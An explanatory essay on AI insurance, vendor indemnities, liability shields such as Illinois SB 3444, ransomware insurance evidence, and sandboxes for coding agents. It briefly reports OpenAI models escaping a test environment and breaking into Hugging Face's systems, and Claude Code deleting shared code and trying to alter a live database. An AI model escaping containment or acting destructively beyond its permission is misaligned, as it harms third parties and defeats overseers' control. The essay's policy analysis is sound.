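Until recently, many companies had insurance for AI accidents without having asked for it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because nothing in them excluded those losses, which lawyers call "silent AI". Its pricing resembles that of the state tank funds, because a company whose premium ignores AI pays the same whether or not it checks its agent's work. CSIS cites a July 2026 estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in cover that they haven't priced. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. The underwriting company would benefit if businesses bought separate AI policies.

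Insurers are now moving to end this arrangement. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American insurance forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which creates text, images, code or other content. The broadest exclusion removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. More than 60 insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI in 2026, and by April regulators had approved over 80% of requests, according to CSIS.

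These figures overstate how much cover has disappeared so far, because insurers with permission to exclude AI may not do so. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to exclude AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who thinks the filings are probably a step towards wider use of the exclusions.

Insurers have trouble pricing AI risks because they often can't see how their customers use AI. A 2025 survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, found that insurers collected little information about AI when deciding whether to offer cover. They also have few claims to learn from. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, is quoted in Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, as describing "very limited claim activity to date". The lack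 of claims also makes it hard to tell whether silent cover has made companies careless.

Specialist AI policies are small. CSIS reports limits of up to $25 million per customer from Armilla and up to $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks in October 2025, and CSIS still used that figure in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly considered *captives*, subsidiaries that insure their own parent company. A captive keeps most of the loss within the group, so it causes less moral hazard than ordinary insurance, but it doesn't bring in an independent insurer to check the parent's precautions.

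For now, this scarcity of insurance limits moral hazard, especially among the largest developers, because companies without cover have to bear their own losses. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. A company that can pay that much has a reason to avoid such losses, though it could still be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages it owes, in a larger disaster.

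Smaller deployers may be judgment-proof already. Suppose the background-check company has $500,000 in assets, and a faulty update gives 2,000 applicants false convictions, costing them $2,000 each. The total harm is $4 million, but the company can lose only $500,000. Taking away its insurance would give it a reason to protect its assets, but not to prevent the other $3.5 million in harm. The applicants would collect at most 12.5 cents for each dollar they lost.

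Exclusions could still protect outsiders by discouraging companies from using AI. CSIS says that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal, and that business customers routinely refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. It worries that this will slow AI adoption, but fewer deployments would also create fewer chances to hurt outsiders. However, the companies that give up AI may be the ones with the most to lose, leaving more of the market to companies with few assets and little reason to be careful.

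Michigan's experience suggests that cover priced according to a company's precautions would be better for outsiders than silent cover or none. Some insurers are moving towards such pricing. Munich Re insures an AI mortgage-screening tool it has tested itself, and underwriters at Beazley ask companies how they manage their AI before agreeing to cover them. But an insurer can only charge for harm that leads to claims. Tank leaks were hard to hide for long, because inspectors examined old tanks and buyers tested the soil before buying a site. A rejected job applicant has no similar way of finding out that an AI agent attributed someone else's criminal record to her.

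## What cybersecurity shows about protected firms and exposed outsiders

The background-check company also stores the addresses, job histories and criminal records of job applicants, who never hired it. If hackers copy those files, the company can call its insurer the same day, but the applicants may not learn of the theft until someone opens a credit card in their names.

Besides exposing data to theft, a company's weak security can hurt other people by letting hackers take over its computers and use them to attack new targets. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) describes how botnets, which are networks of infected machines, send out the malicious emails that let criminals into companies. The owner of an infected machine may not notice, and has little reason to pay to stop it. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security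 engineer Ross Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's remark that people might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop their computers from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

Ransomware creates a third problem. Criminals use this malicious software to encrypt a victim's files, then demand money for the key. Paying may get one company working again, but it also gives the criminals the money and the motive to attack others. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, treats this as an external cost of paying. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which had a $15 million cyber insurance policy, shut down a pipeline carrying fuel to the eastern United States after a ransomware attack and paid the attackers $4.4 million. The payment was meant to help both the company and drivers who were running out of petrol, but it also rewarded the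 gang. The FBI later recovered about half of the money.

### What insured victims pay

Insurance could make ransomware more profitable if companies pay more readily when an insurer will cover the cost. The best data on this come from the Netherlands. *Ransomware Economics* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) examined 481 successful attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2022, using records from the Dutch police and an incident response firm, which businesses hire to investigate attacks and help them recover.

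Insured victims paid more often than uninsured ones, and paid far more when they did. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, so for the 382 attacks with enough information, Meurs and colleagues adjusted for revenue, backups, data theft, the year of the attack and whether the victim used the incident response firm. They treated payment as two decisions, whether to pay and then how much. The table converts some of their results into ratios.

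| | Uninsured | Insured | Ratio before adjustment | Ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims who paid | 24% | 44% | 2.4 (odds) | 0.8 (odds) |
| Average ransom, if paid | €133,016 | €708,105 | 5.3 | 2.8 |

After the adjustment, insured victims were no more likely to pay, but those who did still paid about 2.8 times as much as uninsured victims who paid. Both estimates are imprecise. The margin of error runs from about 1.6 to 5 times for the amount, and from a third to nearly twice the uninsured odds for the odds of paying. Only 33 insured victims paid, and a few very large ransoms pull up the averages. The median ransom among all victims who paid was €35,000.

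News reports differ on whether insurance makes payment more likely. TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance* repeats the unadjusted 44% and 24% figures. The Record's *Who pays, and why* says that insurance was associated with higher ransoms but not necessarily with paying. Meurs's later doctoral thesis is consistent with the earlier paper. Summarizing it in *Double-Extortion Ransomware*, Meurs (2025) names backups as the main influence on whether companies pay and lists insurance among the influences on how much they pay.

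But the adjustment may hide part of insurance's effect. About 52% of victims who used the incident response firm paid, compared with 21% of those known only to the police. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, point out that insurance leads victims to hire such firms. Victims with a firm's help were more likely to negotiate, and those who negotiated were more likely to pay. Insurance could therefore make payment more common by bringing in these firms, even if it makes no difference between victims with the same help. But companies in the worst trouble are probably the most likely to hire a firm, so the unadjusted gap may exaggerate the effect.

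### Why the ransoms are larger

Meurs and colleagues noted in 2023 that moral hazard, the obvious explanation, does not fully fit their findings. Victims can spend an insurer's money more freely, but that should also make more of them willing to pay, which the researchers did not find. They suggested that ethical objections or gaps in cover might explain the difference.

Another explanation, from their 2025 paper, is that many policies also cover revenue lost while systems are down. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack will cost a company €600,000 in lost revenue unless it pays, and that the most it can raise at short notice is €200,000. Without insurance, the attackers settle for €200,000. With a policy that covers 80% of both ransoms and lost revenue, the company can raise €500,000. Its share of that ransom is €100,000, less than the €120,000 it would bear in lost revenue if it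 refused. The company therefore still pays, and the attackers get two and a half times as much as they would without insurance.

Attackers may also demand more when they know a victim has insurance. They often search a company's files after breaking in, and MacColl and colleagues found evidence that attackers use stolen insurance policies to set higher demands and as leverage in negotiations. The Geneva Association also highlights demands tailored to the amount insured. In the Dutch data, Meurs and colleagues reported in 2025 that attackers gave insured victims smaller discounts, as one would expect if they knew about the cover, although this doesn't prove that they did.

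Insured companies may also have more to lose. Companies that depend heavily on their computers are more likely to buy cyber insurance, and they would pay more to get their files back even without it. Adjusting for revenue removes only part of this difference, because companies with the same revenue can depend on their computers to very different degrees. The revenue figures also came from public business databases, which contain errors.

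If insurance caused the whole 2.8-fold difference, it raised what the criminals collected from insured and uninsured victims in the Dutch data from about €18 million to €33 million. Insured victims paid €23.4 million and uninsured ones paid €10 million. Without insurance, the first group would have paid €23.4 million divided by 2.8, or about €8 million. That increase is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate, since some of the difference probably reflects what kinds of company buy insurance. The calculation also leaves out about a third of the ransom money, which came from victims whose insurance status was unknown.

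Backups, by contrast, reduce criminals' income. Only 11% of victims with fully recoverable backups paid a ransom, and after adjustment their odds of paying were about 27 times lower than those of victims without backups. A company that buys backups to protect itself therefore leaves criminals with less money to spend on attacking others.

But backups don't protect people whose personal data the attackers have copied. Many gangs now threaten to publish stolen files as well as encrypting the originals, a tactic called *double extortion*. An insurance claims manager told MacColl and colleagues that the threat of publication had become the main reason customers paid. Paying may not protect the people in the files either, because nobody can easily check whether criminals have deleted their copies. Meurs puts the average loss from an attack at €2.1 million when attackers steal data and about €183,000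 when they don't. Victim organisations reported these losses, so the figures leave out most of the harm to the people in the files.

### Do insurers drive payments?

In a report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, MacColl and colleagues tested the accusation that insurers fund ransomware. After a year of interviews and workshops with people from insurance, law enforcement and incident response, they found "no compelling evidence" that insured victims are much more likely to pay a ransom.

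Almost all the interviewees said that insurers do not tell victims whether to pay a ransom. The best-known counterexample is Lake City, Florida, whose spokesperson said in 2019 that the insurer had made the decision for the city. But someone directly involved told the researchers that the advice had come from a lawyer, and that so many people were on the call that city officials lost track of who was who. Insurers also rarely object when a customer decides to pay, and one American broker had never seen it happen.

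Insurance can even help a victim resist a ransom demand. If the insurer covers lost revenue, the company can spend a few more days trying to restore its files, and a recovery specialist said that even a short delay makes payment less likely. Some insurers also refuse to approve a ransom until negotiators have reduced it. The gang behind the LockBit ransomware complained to victims in its ransom notes that "sneaky" insurers disrupt negotiations by never paying the full insured amount.

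MacColl and colleagues think another accusation, that criminals choose victims because they have insurance, is overstated, because gangs usually break in wherever they can. They send huge numbers of malicious emails or scan the internet for companies with known weaknesses. Some buy access from other criminals, whose advertisements typically give a company's country, industry and revenue but rarely mention insurance. A member of the REvil gang did call insured companies "one of the tastiest morsels" in a 2021 interview, but finding a policy after breaking in and then raising the ransom is much easier than finding insured companies in advance.

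This evidence depends heavily on what people in the business say about themselves, and many of the interviewees worked for insurers or for firms that insurers hire. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* draws on interviews with 65 professionals and identifies ways insurance could encourage or discourage payment. The studies also overlap, since Edward and Anna Cartwright co-wrote the RUSI report and both Dutch papers. Still, the RUSI report and the Dutch data both suggest that insurance has at most a modest effect on how often victims pay but can increase the size of the ransom.

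### Quick recovery, weak prevention

Insurers could offset larger ransoms by making their customers harder to attack, much as Michigan's insurers reduced risk by charging more to cover old fuel tanks. But for most of cyber insurance's history, they focused on limiting claims and restoring computers after an attack, which they did effectively, and largely left security decisions to their customers. A strict insurer could lose business to one that asked fewer questions. Insurers helped companies recover faster, but they also encouraged more attacks by covering ransoms and speeding up their payment.

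Heavy losses eventually changed this somewhat. After ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums and began to demand better security. MacColl and colleagues said in 2023 that it was too early to tell whether the new requirements had reduced attacks.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They argue that insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' cyber risk, and they expect similar problems with AI. Cyber insurers started with little data because most companies didn't have to report attacks and preferred not to disclose them. When criminals changed their methods, old claims became a poor guide to new ones.

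Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were careful. They relied on long questionnaires that could show whether a company used encryption, but not whether it had set it up properly. They based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. To reward good precautions, the background-check company's insurer would have to know how the company's AI agent matches names to criminal records and how often an employee checks the result.

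Even after an attack, insurers may not learn which precautions failed. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers insurers supply to oversee an investigation sometimes don't want this written down, because a plaintiff could use it in court. Leaving it out protects the company and its insurer from lawsuits, but it makes the next attack harder to prevent and can leave people whose data was stolen unable to prove their case. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would likewise help companies limit their liability without making their systems much safer.

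Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to cope better with self-driving cars than with chatbots and agents, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to provide good data, whereas the mistakes of chatbots and agents often go unreported. They are also more doubtful about disasters that could hit many customers at once because they all rely on the same model. They therefore favour laws that require companies to report AI risks and incidents, so that insurers and regulators can learn from them. Cyber insurance is only one market, however, and insurers there face criminals who adapt to defences. Many AI accidents involve no adversary, which should make them somewhat easier to predict.

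### People who feel protected

Individuals can also take computer security risks that fall partly on strangers. Christin, Egelman, Vidas and Grossklags (2011), in *It's All About the Benjamins*, tested how much they would have to pay people to run an unknown program. They advertised the job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and raised the payment over several weeks. The program was harmless, but participants could not know that.

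When the task paid one cent, 22% of the people who viewed it ran the program, and when it paid one dollar, 43% did. Most of those who answered a follow-up survey knew that running unknown programs was dangerous. A malicious program could have used their computers to attack other people, who would have received none of the money.

Participants who had security software were more likely to have malicious software too. Christin and colleagues suggested that this could be risk compensation, meaning that people downloaded more freely because they felt protected. But people may also install security software after an infection, and heavy internet users may be more likely to have both. The researchers varied how much they paid participants, not whether participants had security software. So although the experiment is good evidence that small rewards can overcome caution, it is weak evidence that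 security software makes people careless.

A better experiment would be hard to run. In *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security*, Renaud and Warkentin (2017) treat whether risk homeostasis occurs in computer security as an open question and emphasise how difficult it is to confirm the effect ethically. Researchers could give some people stronger protection and see whether they open more suspicious attachments, but real attachments could harm them and fake ones involve deception. People who know that a university is running the study may also feel safer than they would at home.

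### Who pays for cash-machine fraud

Companies' incentives are easier to study when countries differ on who bears a loss. Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* compares how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, a bank had to refund a customer who denied making a withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible because the bank controlled the machines and the records.

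Anderson reports that banks in these three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The European rule protected banks from their customers' losses much as an insurance policy would have, but there was no insurer with a reason to ask about their precautions.

The comparison covers only a few countries, which may also have differed in how criminals operated or how banks built their networks. Bank customers aren't strictly outsiders, but they couldn't inspect the machines or easily tell which bank's were safest. They therefore had little more control over the risk than a job applicant has over a background check.

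### Hidden and visible protection

Visible protection can also displace crime. If a car has an obvious alarm, a thief may steal the one parked next to it.

Hidden protection can instead reduce the risk to people who don't have it. Lojack is a small radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Cars with Lojack have no window sticker, so thieves can't tell which ones have it. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in American cities where Lojack became available, while other kinds of crime hardly changed. They estimated that people who bought the device received less than a tenth of its total benefit. The rest went largely to other car owners, because any stolen car might lead police to the thief.

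The same device had a different effect in Mexico. The transmitter was as well hidden as in the American cities, but Ford fitted it to every new car of certain models in some states and not in others, so a thief could tell from the model and the state whether a car had one. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro found in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013) that the risk of theft for protected cars fell by about half, but that some of the thefts moved to states where Ford sold the same models without the tracker.

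Weakening the criminals themselves seems less likely to move crime elsewhere. Meurs studied arrests, sanctions, cryptocurrency seizures and other measures against ransomware gangs, and found that nearly half led a gang to stop, with little sign that the crime moved elsewhere.

Ransomware defences may shift or reduce crime in the same ways as car trackers, although these studies didn't measure this directly. Criminals who scan the internet for weaknesses can see which companies have fixed them and move on to those that haven't. Good backups are harder to see from outside, so a gang may break in, discover that the victim can restore everything, and leave with nothing. The more often this happens, the less profitable it is to attack anyone. Insurance policies are usually hidden too, but a gang that finds one has a reason to demand a larger ransom.

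## Indemnities, liability caps and legal shields for AI companies

A company that can't buy enough insurance may hope its AI vendor will pay instead. If the background-check company's agent runs on another company's model, the contract between them determines how they split a loss, and the job applicant isn't a party to it.

A *liability cap* limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. A *legal shield* is a law that stops an injured person from recovering money that someone would otherwise owe her. Unlike an indemnity, which changes who pays her, a shield can leave her unpaid.

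### What AI vendors agree to pay for

Vendors' indemnities mainly cover copyright. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that their authorised use of its models violates intellectual property rights, and pays any resulting judgment. Suppose the background-check company uses a model to write a newsletter, and one paragraph turns out to copy a journalist's article. If the journalist sues and wins, Anthropic pays. As an outsider, she is more likely to collect from a large AI developer than from a small business.

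Microsoft (2024) offers a similar promise to commercial customers of its Copilot assistants and Azure OpenAI Service, which provides OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Google Cloud has separate indemnities for claims about its models' training data and claims about their output. Each vendor attaches conditions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, withdraw the indemnity from customers who turn off or ignore relevant safety features. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces some of Google's exclusions.

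| Vendor | Some reasons a customer can lose copyright cover | Safeguards the customer must use |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | It can't prove that it had the required safeguards in place | For text on Azure: an instruction not to copy, filters for copied text and jailbreaks, and a testing report |
| OpenAI | It should have known the output was infringing, or it altered the output | Any relevant citation, filtering or safety features |
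| Google | It keeps using output after the rights holder complains, or uses a free service | Google's tools for using output responsibly |
| Anthropic | It altered the output, or combined it with other companies' technology | No named filters, but it must follow the usage policy |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also exclude trademark claims that arise when a customer uses output in trade. OpenAI excludes products it is still testing.

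Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets the most detailed conditions. A customer that builds a writing tool on Azure must set the copied-text filter to block matches, not just flag them. It must also block *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. If a customer displays text before the filter has checked it, Microsoft doesn't cover any text that the filter later flags. Customers must also test their products for copied material, deal with any serious problems and keep the results to show Microsoft if someone sues.

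These conditions limit moral hazard, as a strict insurer's do, because a careless customer loses its cover. The indemnity also puts the cost of copying on the vendor, which is best placed to reduce copying because it can train its model to copy less. Customers may still publish more AI-written text because they feel protected. Comparing how much customers publish with covered and uncovered versions of the same service could test this.

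The required safeguards target copying, however. A filter that catches a stolen paragraph won't notice that a criminal conviction belongs to someone else.

### A false conviction

The applicant's complaint has nothing to do with intellectual property, so the vendor's indemnity doesn't apply. According to CSIS, the claims that vendors' indemnities leave out include defamation, employment discrimination, bodily injury and harm from an AI system's autonomous actions. OpenAI makes customers responsible for supervising their agents and for what those agents do. Anthropic leaves customers to decide whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should check it first.

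Suppose the background-check company pays its vendor $24,000 a year. The applicant wins $60,000 from the company, which then tries to recover the money from the vendor. The company would have to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is hard when the vendor never promised accurate output. Even if the company succeeds, Anthropic's terms limit the payment to the previous 12 months' fees, so the company would still have to cover at least $36,000 itself.

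OpenAI's services agreement from May 2025 also caps liability at a year's fees, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct. CSIS treats this as the usual cap among AI vendors, and ConductAtlas' *Liability Cap*, an automated record of companies' terms, lists the same cap for Google Cloud.

The customer also indemnifies the vendor. Under the 2025 OpenAI agreement, a customer must cover claims against OpenAI that relate to applications the customer has built. Anthropic's customers must cover claims that relate to the data they supply, which could include the court records that the agent misread. If the applicant sues the vendor, the background-check company may therefore have to pay the vendor's costs. The liability caps don't apply to indemnities in either direction, so the amount the customer owes the vendor may be unlimited. The vendor's liability to the customer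 for a false conviction is capped at a year's fees.

CSIS reports that large customers accept these terms because they have only a handful of leading vendors to choose from. It also gives the vendors' argument that companies unable to price their own risks can hardly take on their customers' risks too. But these terms leave smaller deployers with losses they can't afford, even when the fault lies in a model that only the vendor can fix.

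The applicant never agreed to the cap, so it doesn't limit what she can recover from the vendor. But she still needs a legal claim against the vendor, and the law on such claims is unsettled. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS notes that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and so had little explicit leverage. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, which OpenAI had not agreed to provide.

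The difference between a cap and a shield matters most when the deployer runs out of money. In the earlier example of a faulty update, 2,000 applicants lost a total of $4 million, and the deployer had only $500,000. The table assumes that the applicants win in court and that, where they can sue the vendor, the vendor has to pay whatever the deployer can't.

| Arrangement | Paid from the company's assets | Paid by the vendor | Left unpaid |
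|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants can sue both companies | $500,000 | $3,500,000 | $0 |
| A law shields the vendor, but the company recovers a year's fees from it | $500,000 | $24,000 | $3,476,000 |
| The vendor indemnifies the company in full | $0 | $4,000,000 | $0 |

In the first row, the vendor might have a right to recover its $3.5 million from the company, but the company has no money left. The vendor therefore has reasons to make its model more accurate and to be wary of customers who couldn't pay for their mistakes, but a legal shield removes them.

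### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the best-known American law limiting an industry's liability for disasters. According to CSIS, Congress passed it because private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear plants at a price utilities could pay. The act has remained in force ever since, and Congress has extended it to 2065.

The act limits liability and requires reactor owners to fund compensation up to that limit. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, regardless of whose plant failed. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation, but victims are not guaranteed any.

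If an accident caused $5 billion of harm, the industry's payments would therefore be enough to compensate everyone in full, even if the plant's owner went bankrupt. If the harm were $50 billion, they would cover about 32% of it. Victims might still do better than without the act, because a utility with $10 billion in assets could pay only 20%. The cap leaves victims worse off only when the companies responsible could have paid more than the fund provides.

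No American nuclear accident has come close to the limit. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to PPC Land (2026).

Economists disagree about how much the cap is worth to the industry. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000. The figures differ so much because the subsidy depends on the chance of an accident larger than any the country has had.

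The effect on safety is also disputed. The cap gives an operator less reason to guard against the worst accidents. Payments into the second layer don't depend on an owner's safety record, much as the state tank funds charged the same for old and new tanks. But an operator in a serious accident loses an expensive plant whatever its legal liability, and a federal agency inspects every reactor. Each owner also has a reason to press the others to be careful, since it would have to help pay for their accidents. There have been too few serious accidents to tell which effect is larger.

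AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, like that required of nuclear plants. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, but doubts that the nuclear scheme could be applied directly to AI. That scheme covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas a single flawed AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies.

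Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, objects that engineers know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents, while nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. He told Politico that having the government cover the largest AI risks without such rules "would be like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks".

### The Illinois bill

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have given AI developers a legal shield without a compensation fund. The bill covers developers of *frontier models*, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing.

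The shield applies to "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

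A developer would escape liability for harm it did not cause intentionally or recklessly if it had published a safety protocol, followed that protocol before releasing the model, and published a report summarising its risk assessments. It could redact trade secrets from both documents. It could skip these requirements for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

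The bill lists subjects that the protocol must cover, such as testing and cybersecurity, but sets no minimum level of safety. A developer could therefore publish a weak protocol, follow it and keep the shield. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes Weil, who calls this "a very weak requirement" in return for near-total protection and argues that companies need the threat of liability to make them worry about extreme risks. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, adds that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the injurer's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness sets a very low bar for developers.

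Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on testing that cuts the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 2% to 0.5%. The testing reduces expected harm by $75 million, so a developer that expected to pay full damages would do it. With the shield, the testing saves the developer nothing in damages unless a court would call skipping it reckless. The developer might still test to protect its reputation.

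A liability shield would make less difference to a developer that couldn't pay the damages anyway. But some developers can clearly pay damages above the bill's $1 billion threshold, since Anthropic could pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The bill also creates an odd incentive, because a developer whose negligence seriously injured 99 people could be liable to all of them, while one that injured 100 could owe nothing.

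The bill protects only developers, so victims could still sue a separate company that deployed the model. As with the 2,000 applicants, they could recover only as much as that company could pay.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, and a spokesperson said the approach reduces the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems "while still allowing this technology to get into the hands" of people and businesses. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified in favour, warning against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a Wired report that this was a change of strategy, since OpenAI had previously mostly opposed bills that would have made developers liable. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

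Cunningham said in April that the bill's final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then returned it to the Assignments committee on 22 May without a recorded committee vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official bill history, *SB3444* (2026).

Illinois legislators passed a different bill that month, according to JD Supra's *Illinois Poised to Set New Obligations for AI Developers*. It sets transparency requirements for large developers. Amendments clarified that it creates no civil liability, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The bill gives victims no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights in place, so it is not a liability shield. Another proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), does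 set out rules for suing developers over defective AI products.

SB 3444 would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping rules. In March 2026, the White House published a framework urging Congress to override state laws on AI development. PPC Land notes that the framework has no legal force, and that as of April no federal or state statute specifically determined whether developers are liable for catastrophic harm. If a federal law overriding state AI laws also blocked ordinary lawsuits under state law, outsiders would lose their main route to compensation.

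### Legal protection in return for verification

Some proposals would require developers to do more than publish documents in return for legal protection. Under one, the government would set safety goals and license *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that check whether AI systems meet those goals. Companies that volunteer and pass would get a certificate, which may include some protection from lawsuits. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) acknowledges that, in simulations, verification has pushed companies to deal with underlying problems instead of just defending themselves.

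Stout doubts that the verifiers would be independent, because the companies they assess would pay them, much as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies. A verifier that wanted to keep a customer might be reluctant to fail it. Verifiers would also need access to private systems and the power to withdraw certificates, so the scheme would depend on strong government enforcement. Stout's more fundamental objection is that the scheme assesses whole systems, whereas the danger comes from particular capabilities and who can use them. Stout suggests monitoring access to the most sensitive capabilities instead.

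CSIS also recommends licensed verifiers, mainly so that insurers can see how companies manage their AI. Insurers could then charge careful companies less without anyone losing the right to sue.

The form of protection affects whether injured outsiders can recover their losses. If a certificate counts only as evidence that a company took reasonable care, an injured person can still try to show that the verifier missed something. If it blocks her claim altogether, she bears the loss even when the verifier was wrong. Full protection would also recreate the activity-level problem that Shavell found with negligence, because a certified company wouldn't pay for the harm it still caused.

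### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme that lets a company test a product while authorities relax some rules or penalties. Unlike a technical sandbox, it doesn't physically limit what an AI system can reach.

Under Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, a company testing AI in a regulatory sandbox remains liable under EU and national law for damage that its experiment does to other people. But if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities can't fine it for breaking the AI Act. If the background-check company tested its agent this way and the agent falsely reported that an applicant had a conviction, the company might escape a fine, but the applicant could still sue.

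A victim's right to sue is only as strong as the underlying liability law. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software, but CSIS reports that victims still mostly rely on national law and expects little change before the end of the decade. Relief from fines also matters less for now, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027.

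American sandboxes rely more on negotiated exceptions. Utah's AI office can agree to reduce a company's fines or give it time to fix a violation before any penalty, and the agreement can also specify when the company must compensate users. Texas allows tests of up to 36 months, and during a test the state can't punish the participant for breaking rules the state has waived. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed a bill that would let companies request two-year exemptions from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total.

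Waiving a rule can expose outsiders to more risk than waiving the fine for breaking it. For example, a rule might require background-check companies to confirm a match with a second piece of identification. If the regulator waived only the fine, a company that skipped the check would still be breaking the law, and an applicant could point to that in court. If the regulator waived the rule, the applicant might have to persuade the court that the check was necessary.

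Little is known about whether sandboxes lead companies to deploy more AI. The closest evidence comes from finance, where Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies that entered the UK financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the following two years. More capital could help a company expand, but the study didn't measure harm to outsiders, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for AI sandboxes. Supervision might also catch faults before a product reaches the public, so even a clear increase in deployment would not show that outsiders were worse off.

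## What people do when AI agents come with guardrails and sandboxes

There is more evidence about technical sandboxes than regulatory ones, because programmers already run AI agents in them every day. A coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands and tests its own work, often on a programmer's own computer. It can do damage there and on other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some mistakes that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, made while working for Anthropic's engineers. It once misread an instruction and deleted code from a shared server, and another time it tried to alter a live database.

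### Four ways to supervise an agent

A programmer can approve each action, isolate the agent in a sandbox, skip the checks, or use a classifier, a second AI model that reads each proposed action and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

| Choice | What checks each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The programmer | Attention fades as requests pile up |
| Sandbox | Nothing, as long as the agent stays inside | Takes work to set up, and some tasks can't run in it |
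| Classifier | A second AI model | Misses some dangerous actions and blocks some harmless ones |
| Skip checks | Nothing | No protection |

A sandbox that guards only the deployer's files doesn't protect outsiders. One that also cuts off the internet stops the agent from emailing a stranger or publishing a customer's data, but many jobs need a connection. The background-check company's agent has to write to courts and former employers, so the company would have to allow the kind of messages that can hurt an applicant.

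Sandboxes also fail. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that approving everything inside a sandbox is safe only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly. Anthropic has put more engineering effort into containing its agents than into supervising them, and says that many of its most surprising security failures have been failures of containment.

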